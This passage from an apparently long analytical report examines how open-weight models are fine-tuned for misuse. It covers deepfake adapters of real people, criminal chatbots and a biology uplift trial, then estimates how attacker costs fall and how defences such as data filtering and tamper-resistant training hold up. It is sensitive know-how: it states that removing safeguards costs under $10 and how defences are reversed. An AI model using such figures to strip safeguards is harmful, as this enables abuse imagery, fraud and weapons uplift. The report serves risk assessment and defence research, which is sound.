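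Developers have since released stronger open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and an attacker would now start from one of these. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if abilities continued to grow at a similar pace.

Wallace and colleagues also noted in a footnote that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so their results help to estimate the most that a novice could achieve with gpt-oss. This reasoning would fail if an expert published a finished model of the same kind, because a novice would then not have to do the training. Wallace and colleagues did not publish their model.

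### Adapters that imitate real people

The best-documented misuse of fine-tuning involves image models and requires very little money. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Civitai, a hub for image models. By the end of 2024 the site offered 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", nearly all apparently intended for realistic pictures of identifiable people. About 80% were LoRA adapters. From the models' descriptions and online guides, the researchers concluded that making one could take as few as 20 pictures, 24 GB of GPU memory and 15 minutes. At $3 an hour, 15 minutes on a rented H100 costs 75 cents.

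The targets included famous people but also lesser-known ones, such as a person with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a sample of about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% imitated women, and no description suggested that the person had consented. Tags and descriptions showed that many were meant for sexual images.

Here too, most people only copied models that others had made. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these had uploaded just one model, while a single account had uploaded 975. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times, or about 5,300 times per uploading account. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, since users' tips for these models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model.

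Downloads don't show how many images people made or what they did with them. The count also relies on uploaders' own tags and leaves out privately shared models.

In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reports finding 202 models on offer on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some of the models imitated identified victims. The foundation's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material in 2025. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. The foundation says that adapters are especially hard to remove because the files are small and work offline.

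Fine-tuning can't account for all of that increase. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and that many more open-source video models became available in 2025. The figures don't separate material made with fine-tuned models from material made with unmodified ones.

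### Criminal chatbots, new and relabelled

There is much less evidence that criminals have trained their own language models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on underground forums, ran on GPT-J-6B, an early open-weight model. That doesn't show whether the sellers trained the model further. Sellers can also rebrand a model that somebody else has modified, or an ordinary commercial service.

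10a Labs' search of GitHub found many products of this second kind. Of 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards, GPT-5 classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could serve legitimate or harmful ends. When 10a Labs looked more closely at the hacking tools, it found ordinary programs that send instructions to an existing model. Their developers had written the instructions and the interface but had not trained a model. At least one imitation of WormGPT was connected to a commercial AI company's service or to a model the company had published.

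The 411 applications are therefore not a count of criminal fine-tunes or of crimes. Most seem to have attracted little interest. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars, or about seven each.

The distinction may hardly matter to a buyer, because a relabelled model without safeguards can write a convincing fraudulent email as well as a specially trained one. But it matters for estimates of what criminals can do, because someone who has only relabelled a model has shown no ability to improve one, and the product can't do anything the underlying model couldn't. Criminals who had trained a better model might keep it to themselves, and neither study would have found it.

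### Do other obstacles matter more?

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that the danger of an open-weight model should be measured by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. By this standard, a model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the explanation is already in a library, or if the hard part comes afterwards, such as obtaining materials, doing delicate laboratory work or getting past a target's defences. OpenAI used a version of this argument when it compared gpt-oss with other open models before releasing it.

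The best available test of the argument for biology is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They worked alone, and their only instruction was safety training and a lesson in using AI models. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

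The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

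Participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got the sequences and materials wrong in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. As the trial went on, people in the AI group came to see the models as less helpful.

These results support the marginal-risk argument for novices in 2025. More than 90% of each group failed at the core tasks, so access to unrestricted AI models didn't remove the main obstacles. A fine-tuned open-weight model probably wouldn't have helped more then, because OpenAI's best attempt with gpt-oss only roughly matched o3. But with nine successes in total, the trial couldn't precisely measure AI's effect on completing the whole sequence. The AI group's true success rate could have been anywhere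 from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high.

The trial is also already out of date as a guide to current models, which make fewer mistakes of the kind that held participants back. It didn't measure how much a model would help people with laboratory training, who wouldn't face the obstacles that stopped most of the novices. A well-funded organisation or a state could hire such people.

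Wallace and colleagues raise a more general problem with marginal risk. If developers compare each new model only with those already available, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous level of risk without any single release looking important. For example, if each release made a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, the attack would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed after ten releases, though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

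How much the other obstacles matter also depends on the crime. Making sexual images of a real person requires no laboratory and is itself harmful. People used to make such images with photo-editing software, but each picture took time and skill, whereas an adapter can produce any number. Here, the marginal-risk argument supports concern about cheap fine-tuning.

Cybercrime is harder to judge. An attacker needs no materials, but still has to break into defended systems. Wallace and colleagues expect most of the catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations, rather than from beginners. These groups already have much of the skill that beginners lack, so a better model could save them labour even if it taught them nothing new.

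## How does the group of able attackers grow over a model's lifetime, and can developers slow it?

Released weights circulate for years. Researchers still run experiments on Llama 2, for example, which Meta published in 2023. If training gets cheaper, someone who can't afford to modify a model now may be able to do so later. Developers can try to raise the cost by training a model to resist fine-tuning, for example, or by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data. In published tests, the attacks on these defences needed at most a few hundred dollars of computing, though in some fields the attacker also needs data that is much harder to get.

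### How long an attacker has to wait

Suppose a change to a model costs *C* today and the cost falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*f<sup>t</sup>*, so an attacker with budget *B* can afford it after:

*t = ln(C/B) / ln(f) years*

The table applies this to a change that costs $1 million, about the smallest computing budget that fits OpenAI's assumptions in its gpt-oss study.

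| Attacker's budget | f = 1.5 | f = 3 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10,000 (skilled individual) | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1,000 (lone novice) | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

An error in the price matters much less than an error in *f*. If the change really costs $2 million, the skilled individual waits about eight months longer at *f* = 3. If *f* is 1.5 instead of 3, the wait is seven years longer.

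The formula applies only to attackers who have to do the training themselves. For changes that people like to share, such as removing safeguards, *B* is the budget of the richest person willing to give the result away. An attacker with a small budget has to wait the full period only for changes that others don't share.

### How fast the costs fall

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects the examples of falling costs in the first four rows of the next table. The other rows use the prices given earlier for Alpaca and for renting H100s. The last column converts each fall into a yearly factor.

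| What became cheaper | Period | Fall | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet | 2017–2021 | $1,000 to $5 | 3.8 |
| Training a model as good as GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | $4.6 million to a tenth of that | 3.2 |
| Computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier | 2012–2019 | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Computing per dollar on machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | Price halved about every two years | 1.4 |
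| Alpaca's training data | 2023–2026 | $500 to $4–15 | 2.7–4.0 |
| Alpaca's training run | 2023–2026 | $100 to $31 | 1.4 |
| H100 on a one-year contract | 2023–2026 | $3.05 to $2.40 an hour | 1.1 |

The GPT-3 row relies on a claim by the company Mosaic, which was selling cheaper training. The ImageNet row is easier to check. Better hardware gives a factor of 1.4. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for this task every nine months, according to research cited by Pilz and colleagues, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Together they give 3.6, close to the 3.8 in the table.

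Published estimates for language models are about 3 and about 6 for pretraining progress. Estimates for catch-up progress, the falling cost of matching what a leading developer has already achieved, range from 16 to 60. None of these figures applies to the attacker in the formula, who starts from a particular set of weights. Much of the progress behind them comes from better model designs and pretraining data, which don't improve existing weights. These advances do help an attacker who is willing to switch to a newer model.

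Alpaca is a better guide to the cost of changing an existing model. Repeating Stanford's project would now cost about $35 to $46 instead of nearly $600, a fall by a factor of a little over 2 per year. Most of the saving comes from cheaper training text. The price of the training run fell no faster than GPUs had improved over the previous decade.

Costs can also fall too suddenly for a yearly rate to describe. In 2025, a $9 run by the Tina team roughly matched the AIME 2024 result that DeepScaleR had reached for $4,500 only months earlier. Even counting all the Tina team's experiments, the price fell far more in that time than any of the yearly factors would suggest. Costs can rise as well, as H100 rents did from late 2025. While *f* is below 1, an attacker whose main expense is computing gets further from the goal.

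The cost of skilled labour has fallen sharply for familiar tasks, because an AI agent can now attempt a training job on a small model for roughly $50. For long reinforcement learning runs on a large model, an attacker still has to find people who have done such work before, and there is no evidence that their pay is falling.

A single *f* can therefore mislead. It is better to let each part of the bill fall at its own rate:

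*cost after t years = computing/f<sub>1</sub><sup>t</sup> + data/f<sub>2</sub><sup>t</sup> + labour/f<sub>3</sub><sup>t</sup>*

For example, suppose the $1 million consists of $900,000 for computing, which falls threefold a year, and $100,000 for examples written by experts, whose price stays the same. An attacker with $200,000 can afford the change after two years. The skilled individual with $10,000 can never afford it, whereas the single-rate formula gave 4.2 years. But if somebody publishes the expert examples, the individual has to pay only for computing and can afford the change after 4.1 years.

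### Which cost holds back each attacker

| Attacker | Main limit now | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Can't tell whether a run has worked | A finished model to download, or agents that judge results reliably |
| Skilled individual | Expert examples, and computing for long reinforcement learning | A public dataset, a better open-weight teacher or cheaper GPU time |
| Criminal group | People who can train models | Agents that can manage large runs |
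| Well-funded organisation | Expert examples and realistic practice environments | A teacher model that already has the skill |
| State | Little in the training itself | – |

The price of GPU time is a major obstacle only for the skilled individual, so forecasts based on hardware prices are of little use for the other groups. Progress in agents matters more for the novice and the criminal group. Agents have improved quickly on PostTrainBench, but only with small models and ready-made scoring, so this progress doesn't yet help the criminal group much.

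### Richer attackers gain too

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of growing efficiency. In their model, hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. When either conversion improves, a fixed level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it, which they call the access effect. Anyone who keeps spending the same amount also reaches a higher level, which they call the performance effect.

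Three kinds of actor with different budgets illustrate this. At first, nobody can train a model with capability X. The biggest spender gets there first, and the smaller ones follow as costs fall, but by then the biggest spender has more capable models. Its lead can grow, since large companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret.

This reasoning was about training from scratch, but it also applies to attackers who fine-tune. How much the rich attacker's lead matters depends on whether the task has a ceiling. Removing refusals has one, because a model that already answers everything can't become more willing. For that task, only the access effect matters, and poor attackers catch up completely. Finding weaknesses in software has no obvious ceiling, so when a skilled individual can afford what a state did three years earlier, the state will be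 able to do more.

The delay gives defenders time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers use their best models to find and repair software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. They warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence. An open release shortens the delay, because people who could never have paid for the original training get the trained model at once.

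Attackers may also have no use for an old model by the time it becomes much cheaper to improve, if they can download a newer open-weight model that already does what the improved one would.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

If an attacker can only just afford an attack, a defence that multiplies its cost by *k* delays them by ln(*k*)/ln(*f*) years, where *f* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. At *f* = 3, a twentyfold increase delays them by 2.7 years. But an attacker with $1,000 doesn't have to wait at all if the same increase raises the cost from 50 cents to $10.

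Most attacks that remove safeguards are about that cheap. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the compute used for its own attacks and for those in earlier research. Each took between 0.38 and 1.83 GPU-hours, which costs less than $10 at $5 per GPU-hour. Researchers test defences against these same attacks, so a defence can pass the usual test and still fail against an attacker with $100.

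In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They surveyed fifteen defences and found two main strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful answers, for instance by training it to keep refusing while developers disturb its weights or internal activity. Others try to make harmful training damage the model, so that it complies with harmful requests but is too impaired to be useful. In both cases the developer has to guess in advance how far an attacker will move the weights, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

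The researchers applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They used LoRA to train each defended model on three passes through a set of 9,000 harmful requests and answers, once at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. An automated judge then rated the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to the person asking, and four standard tests measured general ability.

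In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. In most runs, harmfulness was already rising during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence.

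The 72 increases varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but even before any attack the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 on the ability tests, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary one. On Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.363, but the attack cut the model's ability score from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have little use for that model, which is close to what the second strategy aims for. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one dataset and only three passes, so it is unclear whether VAA would have withstood a longer attack on Zephyr.

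Developers could respond by training models to resist longer attacks. The method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) simulates an attack of many steps, records how far the weights moved, and trains the model to stay safe with that movement added to its weights. Reusing the same movement for many training steps reduces the computation needed. The table shows how often harmful requests from the AdvBench test succeeded after full fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

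| Attacker's training data | Ordinary safety training | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The defence cut the success rate by two-thirds with the first dataset but barely reduced it with the third. The attacker chooses the dataset, so the last row is the best guide to how much protection the model has.

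Feng and colleagues defend against attacks that use reinforcement learning instead of supervised training. These attacks need harmful requests and a program that scores the replies, but no harmful example answers. They also do less damage to the model's general abilities than supervised training does. Reinforcement learning works only if the model gives varied answers for the program to compare, so the defence trains the model to give nearly the same refusal every time. It also adds noise that grows as an attacker pushes the model towards unlikely words, which makes the output incoherent.

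Without the defence, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the harmfulness score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 1% to 79%. With the defence, the score stayed at 0.3%. The defence also withstood several attacks designed to get around it. But a 100-step attack costs less than $10, and one ten times as long would cost less than $100. Until someone runs that longer attack, the results show only that the defence resists attacks made on a very small budget.

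Even a perfect defence of this kind may do little for a developer who also publishes the raw base model, as many do. A base model has few refusals to remove, and someone could train it to follow instructions while leaving out the safety examples. For models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, Feng and colleagues estimate that this takes between 500 H100-hours and 2,560 A100-hours of computing, or roughly $1,500 to $3,300 at the rental prices given earlier. Most of the data is free. The total is beyond a novice's budget but within a skilled individual's, and one person who paid it could publish the resulting model.

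### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A short training run can't bring back knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. This removed 8.4% of the main training documents. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

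To attack the models, the researchers trained them on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subjects. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best earlier defences had withstood. The filtered models held up better than models with other defences.

The same figure looks different in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read O'Brien's paper as reporting 17 hours on two H200 processors for four such attacks. One attack then takes close to 10 GPU-hours, or:

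*10 GPU-hours × $5 = $50*

If the 17 hours were for a single attack, that attack would cost $170. As a check, Tinker charges $0.44 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger model, so 305 million tokens would cost $134. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That slightly overstates the evidence, because 305 million tokens was the longest attack O'Brien's team tried, and they didn't show that it fully reversed the safeguard. But a lone novice's budget would pay for an attack several times longer.

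O'Brien and colleagues accept this. They write that anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more, and they expect data to be the harder part. Experts spent more than $200,000 on the collection that supplied the papers and on its accompanying tests. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. If they're right, filtering works mainly by making attackers obtain expensive data when they would otherwise need only cheap computing. It would hold back novices and skilled individuals until somebody publishes a suitable dataset or an open-weight teacher model can write one.

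This protection disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers of such models have left virus data out of training as a safeguard. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without virus proteins. Removing the virus proteins made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed their results for other proteins.

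The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, which came from a standard protein database. Restoring the lost performance cost $47 to $79 (12 to 20 H100-hours) at 3 billion parameters and about $15 at 650 million. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 to restore. A novice with $1,000 would then have to wait about five to six years at *f* = 1.4, or less than two at *f* = 3. No one has trained a filtered protein model of that size, so this is only a guess.

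In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on the filtered documents and, every 50 steps, added one step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The table shows how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to raise a model with about one billion parameters to the level of an unfiltered one.

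| Defence | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Removing the knowledge after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering single words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

At Tinker's rate for Qwen3-8B, a model eight times as large, the 2.09 million tokens cost 92 cents, a twentyfold increase from about 4 cents. The method is still worth considering because its advantage grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at one billion. The token counts also understate the protection, because the attacked models still did worse on medical questions after they had caught up at predicting medical text.

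Filtering single words and phrases from training data may also work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that with each increase in computing, filtered models improve less in the removed subject than unfiltered models do, so the gap widens.

Filtering has limits that more computing won't fix. O'Brien's filtered models answered questions about the missing subjects well when the prompt included a text containing the answer, though the researchers point out that someone who can find such a text could just read it. Another defence, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the text this way, but no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the text with the question. Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. Other teams found that removing toxic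 text from the training data didn't reliably make a model harder to misuse. Hacking skills would also be difficult to filter out, because they overlap so much with ordinary programming.

### Protected parts and checks by hosting companies

A developer could also publish most of a model and protect the rest. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert an extra layer near the end of the model. If *h* is the row of numbers that reaches this layer, the layer computes:

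*O(h) = ((hW)h<sup>T</sup>)h*

The developer chooses the fixed matrix *W* so that *hW* is close to zero for harmful requests. Every part of the layer's gradient contains *hW* or its transpose, so almost no error signal passes back to the rest of the model, and training on those requests teaches it almost nothing. A second added piece undoes the layer's effect on the answer, so users notice no difference.

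Fine-tuning hardly raised the success rate of harmful requests across six combinations of models and datasets. But Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't remove, bypass or replace the protected part, and has only one 80 GB processor and about 100 harmful examples. With an ordinary open-weight release, an attacker could delete both added pieces and get back essentially the original model, because together the pieces don't change the model's output. Preventing that would require encryption or special hardware, and users would then no longer have all the weights.

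Hosting companies can check the data customers use for training. Feng and colleagues note that filtering this data gives some protection on a hosted service, where customers can't avoid the filter. A filter wouldn't catch everything, because training on even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Such checks matter most for the largest models. Someone can change an eight-billion-parameter model at home on a gaming graphics card, but few people own a machine that can hold Kimi K2.6. Those who don't could still rent a bare server, whose owner normally doesn't see the data.

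Sites that distribute models can remove harmful ones. This does little to stop a determined attacker, because other people's copies stay in circulation. That happened after one of the largest suppliers of models without safeguards disappeared from Hugging Face. Removal may hinder novices more, since they depend on finding a finished model with little effort. Companies can start removing models or checking customers' training data after a release, but developers have to build in the other defences beforehand.

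### What a release assessment should state

An assessment of an open-weight model should state the attacker budget used in the developer's tests, the date of the tests, and a margin for later falls in cost. Without a budget, "resists fine-tuning" could mean resistance to a $5 attack. The budget should list computing, data and staff separately, because their costs fall at different rates. Readers can use the date to work out which teacher models, agents and training methods the testers had.

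The formula also gives the size of the margin. To cover an attacker with budget *B* for *T* years, the developer should test with:

*B × f<sup>T</sup>*

To match what a skilled individual with $10,000 could do three years later, a developer's test would have to cost about $34,000 at *f* = 1.5, $270,000 at *f* = 3 and $10 million at *f* = 10. By this measure, a test using $1 million of computing, the low end of OpenAI's assumption for gpt-oss, would match the skilled individual for about four years at *f* = 3 and an attacker with $100,000 for about two. That amount doesn't account for better data, which an attacker in 2028 could get by using a much better open-weight model as a teacher.

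A single pass-or-fail result also leaves out too much. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability repeatedly as the attack continues, and attacking an undefended model in the same way for comparison. They also borrow a rule from research on attacks against image classifiers, which is that testers should check that doubling the attacker's effort no longer changes the result. If it still does, the test used too little effort to show how far an attacker could get.

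Developers' frameworks require only some of this. OpenAI defines its High level by the help a model gives, not by what an attacker would have to spend to get it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy accounted for later progress by requiring a new assessment after six months' worth of advances in fine-tuning and similar methods. That works for a closed model, because its developer can add safeguards if the new result is worse. Once weights are released, a new assessment can only warn people, so the first assessment has to include a margin for later progress.

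The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to test them with the methods that realistic misusers could apply, and to keep a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment. They choose the size of the margin and don't have to express it as a budget.

The EU's threshold for regulating modified models mainly determines which law-abiding companies have to document and test the models they have changed, since criminals would ignore these duties anyway. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, somebody who changes a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties for it only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Hardly any of the changes described here come near that. O'Brien's longest attack used 305 million tokens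 on a model trained on 550 billion, so it would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach the threshold. Even R1 used only about 5%, judging by its cost of $294,000 on top of a base model that cost roughly $6 million.
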